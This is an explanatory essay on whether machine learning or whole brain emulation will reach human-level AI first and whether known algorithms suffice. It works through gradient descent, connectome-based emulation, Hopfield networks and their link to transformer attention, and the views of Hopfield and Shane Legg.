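# Machine learning or brain emulation: which will reach human-level AI first, and are known algorithms already enough?

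## The two routes and what "first" means

Human-level AI is a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual work a person can. The two main proposals for building one are machine learning and whole brain emulation. Machine learning is the method behind today's language models. Engineers let a training procedure adjust a program's parameters using examples or rewards, instead of writing its rules by hand. Whole brain emulation is still a research programme. Its proponents want to scan a particular human brain and run a computer model that behaves as that brain would.

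People who compare machine learning and brain emulation usually ask which will reach human-level AI first. A related dispute is whether machine learning still lacks some essential algorithm. The sufficiency claim is that the known algorithms, combined and scaled up, are enough. John Hopfield's 1982 model, in which a network of very simple two-state units stores and recalls memories, makes this claim appealing. People often confuse the two disputes.

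### How a learned system is made

Most current AI runs on neural networks. A network takes in numbers (such as the pixels of an image or encoded text), multiplies and adds them in many successive layers, and outputs other numbers. The multipliers are among the network's parameters. They start out random, so the output is useless at first. To improve it, engineers need examples with known answers and an error measure, usually called the loss, which expresses the gap between output and answer as one number.

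The training procedure then lowers the loss by gradient descent. It works out, for every parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter went up a little, and moves each one a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here θ stands for the full list of parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of slopes and η for the step size. Suppose a program multiplies its input by a single parameter w, and should answer 6 when the input is 2. If w starts at 1, the answer is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to w is −16, so a step size of 0.05 moves w up to 1.8. The answer becomes 3.6 and the squared error drops to 5.76. Further steps move w towards 3, the right value. A large model repeats this with billions of parameters, and backpropagation computes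 all the slopes in one backward pass through the network. For a language model, the right answer is the next word or word fragment in an existing text, so it can train on large amounts of text without anyone labelling it.

Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of examples when nobody can supply the right answer but a person or program can score the result, such as whether a game was won or a piece of code passed its tests. The system tries things, and the training procedure makes the choices that preceded a high score more probable. Most large systems still learn by gradient steps, but the feedback is much less detailed because a single score may cover thousands of separate choices.

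Training can work without anyone understanding the finished network, but it doesn't guarantee any particular ability. The loss measures only what its designers put into it, and a network with a low loss on its training examples may still fail on examples unlike them.

### How an emulation would be made

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running a model of it in a body.

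Researchers must record brain activity while the animal is alive, either by making active neurons glow and filming them through a microscope or by inserting electrodes. The mapping comes after death and destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them.

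A connectome is not yet something one can run. Electron microscope images show which neurons connect, but very little of the molecular machinery that sets how strongly one neuron excites or inhibits another. The modeller has to choose an equation for each neuron and then find the numbers that go into it. One of the simplest choices is the integrate-and-fire neuron:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

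Input current I raises the voltage V of a cell with electrical resistance R. The voltage leaks back towards its resting value at a speed set by the time constant τ, and when V crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Even this crude model needs a time constant and a threshold for every cell, and a strength and sign for every synapse. Models that follow individual ion channels need far more parameters. The modeller also has to add rules of plasticity, since a brain model whose synapses never changed could not form lasting memories the way a brain does.

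Where recordings exist, the modeller tunes these numbers until the model reproduces the recorded activity. Without recordings, the modeller has to infer them from structure alone, and many different settings will fit. This would be the normal situation for a human brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution, even in the worm. They therefore propose to learn how structure relates to function in small animals and apply this to large brains. The builders then put the finished model in a simulated or robotic body, where they can compare its behaviour with the original's.

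Both routes produce a long list of numerical parameters on a computer, and emulation researchers now use gradient-based fitting to find some of theirs. But machine learning researchers judge parameters by how well the system does its task, while emulation researchers judge them by how well they reproduce a particular brain, including its flaws.

The size of that list depends on the animal. The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, except for 302 and 139,000, the counts researchers usually quote for the worm and the fly.

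| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 (usually 302) | 0.002 (whole body) |
| Fruit fly, adult | 130,000–140,000 (usually 139,000) | 0.04 |
| Mouse, adult | 63–70 million | 420–460 |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1.0–1.4 million |

Estimates of the number of synapses in the human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The most precise count is for the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at 164 trillion, give or take 17 per cent.

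The widely cited figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to four male brains, so small a sample that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. Another laboratory used the same method on five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion, and no one has explained the difference. This hardly matters for emulation, because a model needs at least one number per synapse, and the synapse count is uncertain by a factor of ten, while the neuron count is uncertain by a factor of less than two.

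### Emulation, simulation and inspiration

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, divides the range between training a network from scratch and copying a person into three paths. In de novo AI, programmers devise algorithms that produce intelligence but need not resemble the brain's. Neuromorphic AI, or brain-inspired AI, copies certain key features of the brain's architecture. Whole brain emulation copies a particular person. Eth places the simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between neuromorphic AI and emulation, rather than on a path of its own.

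Eth's paths also differ in what they require. De novo AI needs hardware and AI research. Brain-inspired AI needs hardware and a conceptual, possibly incomplete, understanding of how the brain works. Emulation needs more hardware than brain-inspired AI and a great deal of neuroscientific detail, and Eth thinks it also needs probes small enough to observe synapses in a living brain. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose 2008 roadmap set out the emulation programme, thought destructive scanning and laboratory experiments on neurons could be enough without such probes. Part of Eth's case is that the brain has many components besides neurons, including glial cells, which he says outnumber neurons ten to one. That ratio is out of date. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives 84 billion non-neuronal cells and 86 billion neurons, though Eth's point that glia influence signalling does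 not depend on the ratio.

In this subject, "simulation" most often means a computer model with brain-like parts or brain-like size that need not reproduce any particular brain's behaviour. A supercomputer running 86 billion simplified neurons with made-up wiring would qualify. Zanichelli and colleagues instead use the word for a model that matches a system's outputs without reproducing the internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. They also require a "whole brain" model to include at least 90 per cent of the neurons.

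Eth's distinction between de novo and brain-inspired AI has not held up so well, because artificial neural networks borrowed their basic unit from neuroscience, yet engineers develop them mostly by trial and error on tasks. To decide which route came first, it is more useful to ask where a system's parameters came from. If they came from training on tasks, the system belongs to machine learning, however brain-like its layout, and if they came from a scan of an individual's brain, it is an emulation. A generic brain simulation that reached human level without task training or an individual's scan should count as a separate outcome.

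### Three strengths of the sufficiency claim

"Known algorithms are enough" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

The boldest version is that known algorithms need only more computing power and data. Its best support is the scaling laws, the finding that the loss of language models falls along a smooth curve as computing power and data grow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, notes that further gains on benchmarks would not settle the matter, because both camps expect them. It proposes looking instead at whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more get better at unfamiliar kinds of problem, causal inference and long multistep tasks. If those abilities stalled while computing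 power kept growing, the pure scaling version would be much less plausible, and it would be false if the stall ended only when someone added a different kind of component. Data could also run short. The report cites an estimate that language models will have used up the stock of high-quality public human text between 2026 and 2032, and whether machine-generated text can fully replace it is an open question.

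A more modest version is that no single known algorithm is enough at any scale, but several combined in one system are. Such a system might combine text prediction with reinforcement learning, search and a writable memory. Suppose well-funded teams with ample computing power repeatedly built such systems, and every one lacked the same ability, such as learning a new job over months without losing old skills. If a newly invented learning rule then supplied that ability, combining known algorithms was not enough. One failed system would prove little, because its builders may have combined the parts badly.

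That excuse leads to the weakest version, which says that known algorithms are enough if they are combined and supported by a lot of engineering, such as cleaning data, designing rewards, connecting tools and catching errors. This version is the most plausible and the hardest to refute, because a defender can call any improvement "engineering" after the fact. Testing it therefore requires a rule, set in advance, for what counts as a new algorithm. One workable rule is to count any change that alters how the system learns from experience or how it combines information while running. The decisive test would then be to remove the new algorithm from the first human-level system. If the system drops below human level, and no arrangement of older algorithms restores it with a feasible amount of computing power, then the weakest version is false, and so are the stronger ones.

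Each version also needs a date. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so "known algorithms are enough" meant something different in 2016 than it does in 2026. In practice, people also mix the versions. The position that Sarma and colleagues label "continuation and sufficiency" includes continued scaling, add-ons such as tool use and retrieval, and incremental changes to the architecture, so it could still be right if pure scaling failed.

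### Why the two questions come apart

Machine learning could reach human level first through an algorithm that nobody has found yet, in which case the claim that known algorithms are enough would be false. Or an emulation could arrive first, and ten years later somebody could train a human-level system using only the algorithms of 2026. The claim would then have been true all along, even though emulation came first. An emulation's success would not be much evidence about the claim, because the emulation would copy the brain's learning rules whether or not anyone had worked out how they relate to known algorithms.

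The questions do bear on each other through probability. Write S for "known algorithms are enough" and L for "learning gets there first":

$$P(L) = P(S)\,P(L \mid S) + (1 - P(S))\,P(L \mid \text{not } S)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that learning would come first with probability 0.99 if S is true and 0.9 if it is false. Someone who gives S a 60 per cent chance then gets about 0.95 for learning, and someone who gives it only 10 per cent gets about 0.91. So people can disagree sharply about S and still nearly agree about which route will come first. Someone who doubts S should favour emulation only if they also think the missing algorithm will take longer to find than emulation will take to work. Sarma and colleagues describe a form of scepticism that bears on how long that search would take, in which current systems may be unable even to invent the designs that would succeed them. If they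 can invent them, the search could be short.

### What counts as human-level, and as first

The answer can also depend on the definition of human-level AI. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". A learned system could pass that test while failing at things any adult can do, so this definition favours machine learning. Sarma and colleagues report that others compare a system with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57 per cent on that scale, with long-term memory among the gaps. Requiring the full range of abilities suits emulation better, because a faithful copy of an ordinary person would have all of that person's abilities at once.

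Some forecasters set a higher standard, which is to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. This standard favours machine learning again, because no single person meets it, so no single unmodified emulation would either. Speed matters too, since a perfect emulation that took a year to think through an hour's work would match a person's abilities but be useless as a worker. Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

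"First" also needs a definition. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the organisation that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably changes society. Electricity raised productivity across American manufacturing only two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. The natural way to compare the two routes is by which first produces a system that meets the chosen definition, even if outsiders learn of it only later. If a human-level learned system went on to help scientists build an emulation, machine learning would still have come first. If learned systems below human level helped build the emulation, for instance by tracing neurons in brain images as they already do, and it reached human level before they did, emulation would have come first.

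## Theory: what Hopfield's networks show

The idea that simple, known rules might be enough for intelligence gets much of its appeal from physics, where many simple parts together often do what no single part can. A sound wave, for example, needs many air molecules to carry it. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, asked whether computation could arise in the same way. Evolution does not plan circuits as an engineer does, so perhaps some of the brain's abilities appear by themselves once enough simple neurons interact.

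Hopfield chose memory as his test case, in particular the ability to retrieve a whole item from part of it. His example was a reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. A good memory should find it from "Wannier, (1941)" alone, and even from the misspelling "Vannier". An ordinary computer memory looks up items by location, so it needs extra software to do this. He wanted a network that could do it without extra software.

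### The 1982 model

A Hopfield network consists of N units, each either on or off. Hopfield wrote these states as 1 and 0, but later papers mostly use 1 and −1, which simplifies the formulas. *Moving boundaries* (Bialek, 2024), an account of the work that won Hopfield a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, also uses 1 and −1. Every pair of units has a weight. A positive weight favours the two units having the same state, and a negative weight favours opposite states.

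To store P patterns, one sets the weight between units i and j to

$$w_{ij} = \sum_{\mu=1}^{P} \xi_i^{\mu}\,\xi_j^{\mu}, \qquad w_{ii} = 0$$

where ξ with the indices i and μ is the state of unit i in pattern μ. Each pattern adds 1 to the weight if the two units agree in it and subtracts 1 if they differ. This is a form of Hebb's rule, the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal from the 1940s that a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. Nobody has to compute an error or a gradient. Each weight depends only on the two units it joins, which Bialek finds surprising, because the states in which a network comes to rest are a property of the whole network.

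During recall the weights stay fixed. The user sets the units to a partial or damaged pattern, and then the units update one at a time, in random order:

$$s_i \leftarrow \operatorname{sign}(h_i), \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\, s_j$$

Each unit adds up the states of the others, multiplied by the weights, and takes the sign of the total. If the total is exactly zero, it stays as it is. To see where this leads, Hopfield assigned every state of the network a number, which he called its energy by analogy with physics:

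$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\, s_i\, s_j$$

The energy is low when most pairs of units are in the relation that their weight favours. It can never rise during recall. The terms that involve unit i add up to −s_i h_i, so a change Δs_i in that unit changes the energy by

$$\Delta E = -\Delta s_i\, h_i$$

A unit changes only towards the sign of h_i, so Δs_i and h_i have the same sign, their product is positive, and the energy falls. The network has a finite number of states, and since every change lowers the energy, it can never return to a state it has left. It must eventually stop in a state where no change to a single unit would lower the energy further. The proof requires the weight from i to j to equal the weight from j to i. Earlier theorists had worked with more general networks, and according to Bialek, Hopfield made progress by restricting himself to symmetric weights.

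Suppose a network of four units stores the single pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) and starts from (1, 1, 1, −1), in which unit 2 is wrong. The table lists the weight of each pair of units and the pair's contribution to the sum of w_ij s_i s_j before and after unit 2 updates.

| Pair | Weight | Contribution at the start | Contribution after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
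| 1 and 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Energy (minus the total) | | 0 | −6 |

The input to unit 2 is (−1)(1) + (−1)(1) + (1)(−1) = −3, so the unit switches from 1 to −1. The formula for the change in energy gives −(−2)(−3) = −6, which matches the table. The network has now reached the stored pattern, and no further update changes it. The order of updates makes no difference here, because units 1, 3 and 4 would not have changed if they had been updated first.

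The mirror image (−1, 1, −1, 1) also has an energy of −6 and is equally stable, although nobody stored it. From (1, 1, −1, −1), which differs from the stored pattern in two places, the network ends up in either the pattern or its mirror image, depending on which unit updates first.

### How much the network can hold

All the patterns share the same weights, so they interfere with one another. When the network is in a stored state, that pattern's contribution to the weights pushes every unit towards the right value, while the other patterns together add a random push that grows with their number. Hopfield calculated the effect for 100 units and 10 patterns. In his original notation, the correct push is 50 and the random one is typically about 21, which gives each unit a 0.9 per cent chance of being wrong. From this he estimated that about 40 per cent of the patterns would be free of errors,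 but in his simulation 60 per cent were.

With 5 patterns in 100 units, recall was almost always exact. With 15, about half the patterns came back with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended up quite different. Hopfield therefore put the limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit. Physicists later calculated a more precise figure of about 0.14, so a network of 1,000 units can hold about 140 random patterns if a few wrong units are acceptable. As Bialek explains, in very large networks this limit is a phase transition, like the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism. Just below the limit, the network still settles close to one of the stored patterns, but above it the final state resembles none of them.

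Below the limit, the memory works well but not perfectly. Hopfield stored 5 patterns in 30 units and started the network from random states. About 85 per cent of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, and 10 per cent ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. When the starting state differed from a stored pattern in at most five units, the network settled into that pattern more than 90 per cent of the time.

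A Hopfield network can store new patterns at any time, but once their number exceeds its capacity, it can't retrieve any of them. Hopfield's remedy was to cap the weights at 3 and −3. The network could then keep learning indefinitely, but it retained only its most recent patterns, with a little more noise. Continual learning in the full sense would also keep the old ones.

### Dense associative memories

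A limit of 0.14 patterns per unit makes the original network almost useless for large tasks. If each unit stands for one pixel of an image, the network can store far fewer images than an image has pixels. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, removed this limit by changing the energy function. They wrote it as

$$E = -\sum_{\mu=1}^{P} F\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \xi_i^{\mu} s_i\right), \qquad F(x) = x^n$$

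The inner sum is the overlap between the current state and a stored pattern, the number of units that agree minus the number that differ. With n = 2 this is the 1982 model, apart from a constant and a factor of two. A larger n gives a close match more weight relative to a chance resemblance. In a network of 100 units, a perfect match has an overlap of 100 and an unrelated random pattern typically has one of about 10. Squaring the overlaps makes the unrelated pattern contribute a hundredth as much as the matching one. Cubing them reduces that to a thousandth, so the network can store many more patterns before the unrelated ones together outweigh the matching one.

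The capacity grows as N to the power n − 1. For recall without any errors, Krotov and Hopfield derived a limit of

$$P_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{2\,(2n-3)!!}\,\frac{N^{\,n-1}}{\ln N}$$

where the double exclamation mark means the product of every second whole number down to 1. For 1,000 units this comes to about 72 patterns with n = 2 and about 24,000 with n = 3.

A higher power also lets the network compute functions that the original could not. The standard test is XOR, whose output is 1 when its two inputs differ and −1 when they are the same. Krotov and Hopfield stored the four correct combinations of inputs x and y and output z as patterns in a network of three units. With n = 2 the energy is −12 in every state, so it does not distinguish the right output from the wrong one. With n = 3 the energy is 24xyz, which is lowest when z has the opposite sign to xy, as XOR requires.

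They then tried handwritten digits, with 784 units for the pixels of an image, 10 for its label and 2,000 stored patterns. They started from random patterns and used backpropagation, not Hebb's rule, to adjust them until the network labelled the training images correctly. With n = 3, every network they show had an error rate below the 1.6 per cent that was the best published result for comparable networks trained by plain backpropagation. They also showed that such a memory is mathematically the same as an ordinary network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output). The case n = 2 corresponds to the rectified linear unit, already the usual building block of deep networks. So the 2016 result explained and extended a kind of network that engineers were already training, without changing the training method.

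Nobody knows whether brains contain dense associative memories. Dmitry Krotov, now at IBM, explains in IBM Research's *In search of AI algorithms that mimic the brain* that the mathematics requires three or more neurons to interact at a single point, while most neuroscientists think a synapse joins only two. Additional neurons might produce the same effect, and so might astrocytes, non-neuronal cells that touch many synapses at once. Krotov and his colleagues have modeled the astrocyte version mathematically but have not tested it on living cells.

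### From memory to attention

In 2017 Mete Demircigil and colleagues replaced the power in the energy function with an exponential. For patterns made of 1s and −1s, this raised the capacity of a network of N units to 2^(N/2) patterns, or about a thousand trillion for 100 units. At that load every stored pattern is still a resting state, but the region around it from which the network can correct errors shrinks to nothing.

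Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential version to units that can take any value instead of only two. Call the current state q and the stored patterns x₁ to x_P, all of them lists of d numbers. The energy becomes

$$E = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln \sum_{\mu=1}^{P} e^{\beta\, x_\mu \cdot q} \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, q \cdot q \;+\; \text{constant}$$

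and the rule that lowers it is

$$q_{\text{new}} = X\, \operatorname{softmax}(\beta\, X^{T} q)$$

X is the table with the stored patterns as its columns. The network multiplies q by each pattern to measure their similarity. The softmax function turns these similarities into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest share going to the most similar pattern. The new state is the average of the stored patterns, weighted by these shares. β determines how strongly the best match dominates.

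Suppose the memory holds (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 1, 1), and the query is (1, 0, 1, −1), with the second entry missing. The similarities are 3 and 1. With β = 1 the shares are 0.88 and 0.12, and one update gives (1, −0.76, 1, −0.76). Further updates bring the second and fourth entries to about −0.96, close to the first pattern. With β = 0.5 one update brings those entries only to −0.46, and further updates move the result towards (1, 0, 1, 0), the average of the two patterns. The same rule can therefore retrieve one memory or blend several. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that if a pattern differs enough from the others, a single update almost reaches it, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the difference grows.

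Attention, the central operation of a transformer, has the formula

$$\operatorname{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q K^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) V$$

For every word or word fragment in its input, a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with all the keys, turns the similarities into shares with softmax, and uses the shares as weights to average the values. The shares are the same as in the Hopfield update if the keys are the stored patterns, each query is a starting state, and β is one divided by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in a key. To match the rest of this computation, learned tables of numbers convert the words into queries and keys before the Hopfield update, and another learned table converts the retrieved average into the output. In ordinary transformers, this last table acts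 directly on the words, so the values need not be related to the keys.

### What the equivalence establishes

The match is exact for the way attention looks things up, and it explains how an attention step can pick out one relevant item among very many. Ramsauer and colleagues also used it to classify what trained transformers do. They found that attention in the early layers mostly averages over all the items, while later layers average over smaller groups of similar items.

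The equivalence does not extend to the whole transformer. IBM Research's interview with Krotov lists the parts it omits: the feedforward layers between attention steps, the rescaling of numbers, and the connections that skip layers. In the *Energy Transformer* of 2023, Krotov and his colleagues fitted all of these into a single energy function, but they had to design a new architecture to do so. He also notes that an associative memory's stored patterns stay constant while it runs, whereas a transformer computes new keys for every input. A transformer also normally performs only one update per layer, so the proof that repeated updates come to rest does not describe its usual operation. When the values are independent of the keys, the output is no longer a blend of the stored patterns, and repeating the step need not lower the energy.

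The equivalence also leaves out learning, which is the more serious omission for the claim that known algorithms are enough. Hebb's rule sets the numbers in a Hopfield network in one pass, but the numbers in a transformer come from backpropagation over enormous amounts of text. The equivalence covers only what happens once those numbers are set. Engineers had also been using attention for about six years when the proof appeared, so the theory explained an algorithm that already worked. That is useful, but it gives little reason to think that theory can show when the list of necessary algorithms is complete.

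Theorists have continued this work. The review *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (2026) attributes the renewed interest in Hopfield models to their similarity to transformers, and describes applications far from AI, such as modeling how cells acquire their identity. *Phase Kernel Lifts Capacity of Dense Associative Memory* (2026) is part of the search for energy functions that store even more patterns, and *Free energy landscape of Dense Associative Memory* (2026) studies how these memories behave as physical systems. Other recent work connects them to diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators. All of this adds to the theory of how networks store and retrieve patterns, which is a separate problem from how a system should acquire them.

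### From simple units to sufficiency

The argument that people build on this work can be set out in four steps:

1. Large numbers of simple units can compute things collectively that no single unit can.
2. This collective behaviour survives when a model leaves out most of the detail of the real system.
3. Brains are systems of this kind.
4. So simple rules that we already know may be enough for human-level AI.

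There is no serious doubt that simple units can compute collectively. Hopfield's network retrieves whole items from fragments and sorts new inputs by their resemblance to stored ones. With a small change to its thresholds, it can also signal that an input is unfamiliar. Hopfield and David Tank later built networks whose resting states were solutions to the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a list of cities. Today's language models are better evidence, because their units are about as simple and their abilities are far greater.

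But the units do not determine which abilities appear. When Hopfield gave his units random weights, they settled into a few stable states that were not useful. He added terms to the weights to make the network recall memories in sequence, but it never got through more than four states, and not reliably even then. He also assumed that an earlier process had turned raw sights and sounds into suitable features. A system that recalls well can therefore lack abilities that any human-level system would need.

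Hopfield's attempts to damage his own model provide some of the evidence that detail does not matter. He replaced every weight with its sign, which kept whether two units should agree but not how strongly. At the same error rate, the network could still store about 64 per cent as many patterns as before. He also made every connection one-way, which breaks the symmetry that the energy proof requires. The network made more errors but still settled into stable states. *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties* (Hopfield, 1984) extended the results to units with a continuous range of activity, which are closer to real neurons. *Eight challenges in developing theory of intelligence* treats the Hopfield model as a leading example of a description that may hold whatever the underlying details.

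These tests covered only recall, in networks of at most 100 units. Later work on the same model showed that some details matter a great deal. Changing one exponent from 2 to 3 raises the capacity from a fraction of N to a multiple of N² (ignoring logarithms) and makes XOR easy instead of impossible. Small changes barely affect the network below the critical load, but a small increase in load across the phase transition destroys recall. Physicists can derive sound from the forces between molecules, so they know which of its properties don't depend on those forces. Nobody has such a derivation for human reasoning, so nobody can say which features of the brain a model can safely leave out.

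If the premise about detail holds, it helps whole brain emulation as well as machine learning, because the unknown strengths of the connections are one of the main obstacles to emulation. If a brain behaved like Hopfield's network with its weights reduced to signs, a scan would need to capture only which neurons connect and whether each connection excites or inhibits. The microscopy would be less demanding, and the emulation could run on a smaller computer. The capacity lost by reducing the weights to signs would still matter for a copy of a particular person, since memories in such a network exist only in the weights. If the brain was storing close to its limit, many of those memories would be lost. The copy might then keep the general abilities of a human brain without the individual's past, which would make it more of a brain simulation than an emulation.

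Brains resemble Hopfield's networks in some ways. Brain activity is spread over many neurons, people can recall a whole song from one line, and shortly before Hopfield wrote, experiments had found synapses that roughly follow Hebb's rule. Other features fit less well. Connections between real neurons are not symmetric, and a given synapse either excites or inhibits. Evolution and development have also given the brain a great deal of structure, while Hopfield deliberately gave his network almost none. In 1982 he wrote cautiously that collective behaviour "may be" the bridge between simple circuits and the complex abilities of higher nervous systems. Neuroscience, rather than this model, has to establish how closely the brain's learning, including its learning from reward, matches known algorithms.

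The final step of the argument is the weakest. If all the premises are true, some arrangement of simple units, with some rule for setting their weights, is enough for human-level intelligence, but this doesn't show that anyone has found the arrangement or the rule. The premises were already available in 1982, and a reader could have used them to conclude that the algorithms known then were enough. Those algorithms did not include attention, or backpropagation as a practical way to train networks with hidden layers, and today's systems depend on both. The same argument therefore cannot show that no more discoveries are needed now.

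The history that followed Hopfield's paper is better evidence, though it supports both sides. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* (2024) recounts how Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski turned the Hopfield network into the Boltzmann machine. They added hidden units, which do not represent the data directly, and let the network sometimes move to a state of higher energy instead of always lowering it. They found a rule that adjusted the weights until states like the training data became probable. The machine could learn what its examples had in common, but it learned too slowly for most practical purposes. Backpropagation, which Hinton worked on with David Rumelhart around the same time, was much more useful. It needs units with continuous values, which Hopfield's 1984 paper had already introduced.

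Progress then stalled again because backpropagation took impractically long in networks of about five layers or more. In the early 2000s Hinton got round this by first training each pair of layers as a simplified Boltzmann machine and only then applying backpropagation to the whole network. Within a few years, graphics processors were fast enough to train deep networks from a random start, and researchers dropped the extra stage. Faster hardware was not the only reason, since Krotov and Hopfield also credit the rectified linear unit with speeding up learning. Still, an algorithm that had seemed essential became unnecessary once there was more computing power, and defenders of the sufficiency claim expect the same of whatever current systems seem to lack. Bernhard Mehlig, a physicist who teaches the subject, told Physics Today that he had learned it from books of the 1980s and that "not much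 is new", referring to the basic form of the networks and how they learn. Attention came into use only around 2014, and it is a new algorithm if changes in how a system combines information are counted as new algorithms.

### Hopfield's own view

Others have used Hopfield's work to argue that known algorithms are enough for human-level AI, but he did not make that claim in his 1982 paper. In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*John Hopfield*), he took a position closer to the opposite.

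Hopfield said his own model gave no insight into learning and showed only how something already learned could be expressed, such as how a face might bring back a name. It offered no reasonable explanation of how the connections came to be right. The equivalence between Hopfield networks and attention likewise doesn't explain how transformers learn.

Hopfield expected progress to come in rounds. In each round, AI researchers take the current picture of neurobiology, pretend it is good enough and do everything they can with it. The results are interesting until the work "grinds into the sand", and then another idea from neurobiology lets them go much further. He did not know how many rounds it would take to make something human. When Fridman suggested it might be a couple, Hopfield answered that "it might be a couple more".

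Hopfield thought AI should borrow feedback from the brain. Signals in the brain travel in loops, so a person can close their eyes and think about a chess position for minutes without any new input. He compared a network that passes signals in only one direction to a big computer that runs for a single clock cycle. He conceded that one can always unroll a loop into a longer one-way network, but said the network's size would grow exponentially. Language models now have a limited loop, because each word they generate becomes part of the input for the next. This partly addresses his objection, although all the information has to pass through the generated text before the next cycle can begin.

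Rhythms were another example. Neurons that fire at similar rates can fall into step, as pedestrians did on London's Millennium Bridge when it began to sway. Other neurons could detect this synchrony, so evolution may have put it to use. Hopfield compared it to his first car, whose wheels shook above 45 miles an hour. No engineer had intended the shaking, but it made a good speedometer. He said such rhythms were "utterly absent" from the systems at Google, and that artificial networks used no collective properties at all. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that collective behaviour survives the loss of detail. If the brain computes with accidental properties of its hardware, a simplified model may leave out what matters. But Hopfield offered the rhythms as a possibility, and he acknowledged that AI researchers might regard them as a by-product.

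He also objected to separating training from use. Engineers train a network, then switch learning off when they use it. "That's not biology," he said. Synapses in the brain keep changing while it computes, and he had come to think that even a model of associative memory had to include this. His own 1982 model holds the weights fixed during recall.

His last doubt was about unfamiliar situations. He thought a trained network was reliable within the range of its examples but unpredictable outside it. If a ball rolls across the street at dusk and the training data contained nothing similar, the network will not infer that a child may be running after it. Systems trained on a large part of the world's text have a much wider range of examples, so experiments are needed to find out how far this is still true of them.

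Some of his remarks favour the other side. He said one of his biggest surprises was how well learning systems plainly unlike biology work, and he expected the simple ones to "conquer big aspects" of the problem. He also thought that much of intelligent behaviour is just large associative memories at work, which is about as close as he came to claiming that known algorithms are enough. His doubts don't amount to a case for emulation either. In the rounds he described, engineers borrow a principle from the brain and build it into a trained system, so machine learning could still reach human level first, with the help of algorithms that nobody had in 2020.

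## Neuroscience: do the brain's parts match known algorithms?

In December 2009 Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind the following year, wrote a blog post called *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He had spent much of the year learning neuroscience in London and had come to think that the brain looked like a sensible design for a machine with general intelligence. Several of its main parts seemed to correspond to algorithms that engineers already had. If so, the brain is evidence that known algorithms are enough for human-level AI, because it shows what they can do when combined well. Hopfield, by contrast, expected AI to need several more ideas from neurobiology.

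### Legg's argument and similar ones

Legg thought computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, so the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He regarded reward learning as largely understood. The brain seemed to use a form of temporal-difference learning, which updates a prediction of future reward from the gap between successive predictions. It also seemed to have features that an engineer might add to such a system, such as internal rewards for finding useful information. When Legg asked leading researchers whether they would understand reinforcement learning in the human brain within ten years, they said they already had a pretty good idea of how it worked.

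He called the cortex the "really tough nut to crack". Better wiring maps would not explain much by themselves, and researchers could hardly observe the cortex at work, so he expected neuroscientists who studied it to be of little use to AI for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would fill the gap on its own. He thought that within ten years, deep belief networks (the stacked Boltzmann machines with which Hinton had revived deep learning) and similar methods would produce learned hierarchical models powerful enough to do the cortex's job.

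So Legg thought that the algorithms of 2009 were missing one large piece and that existing lines of research would supply it. Transformers, which appeared eight years later, were not among the methods he listed.

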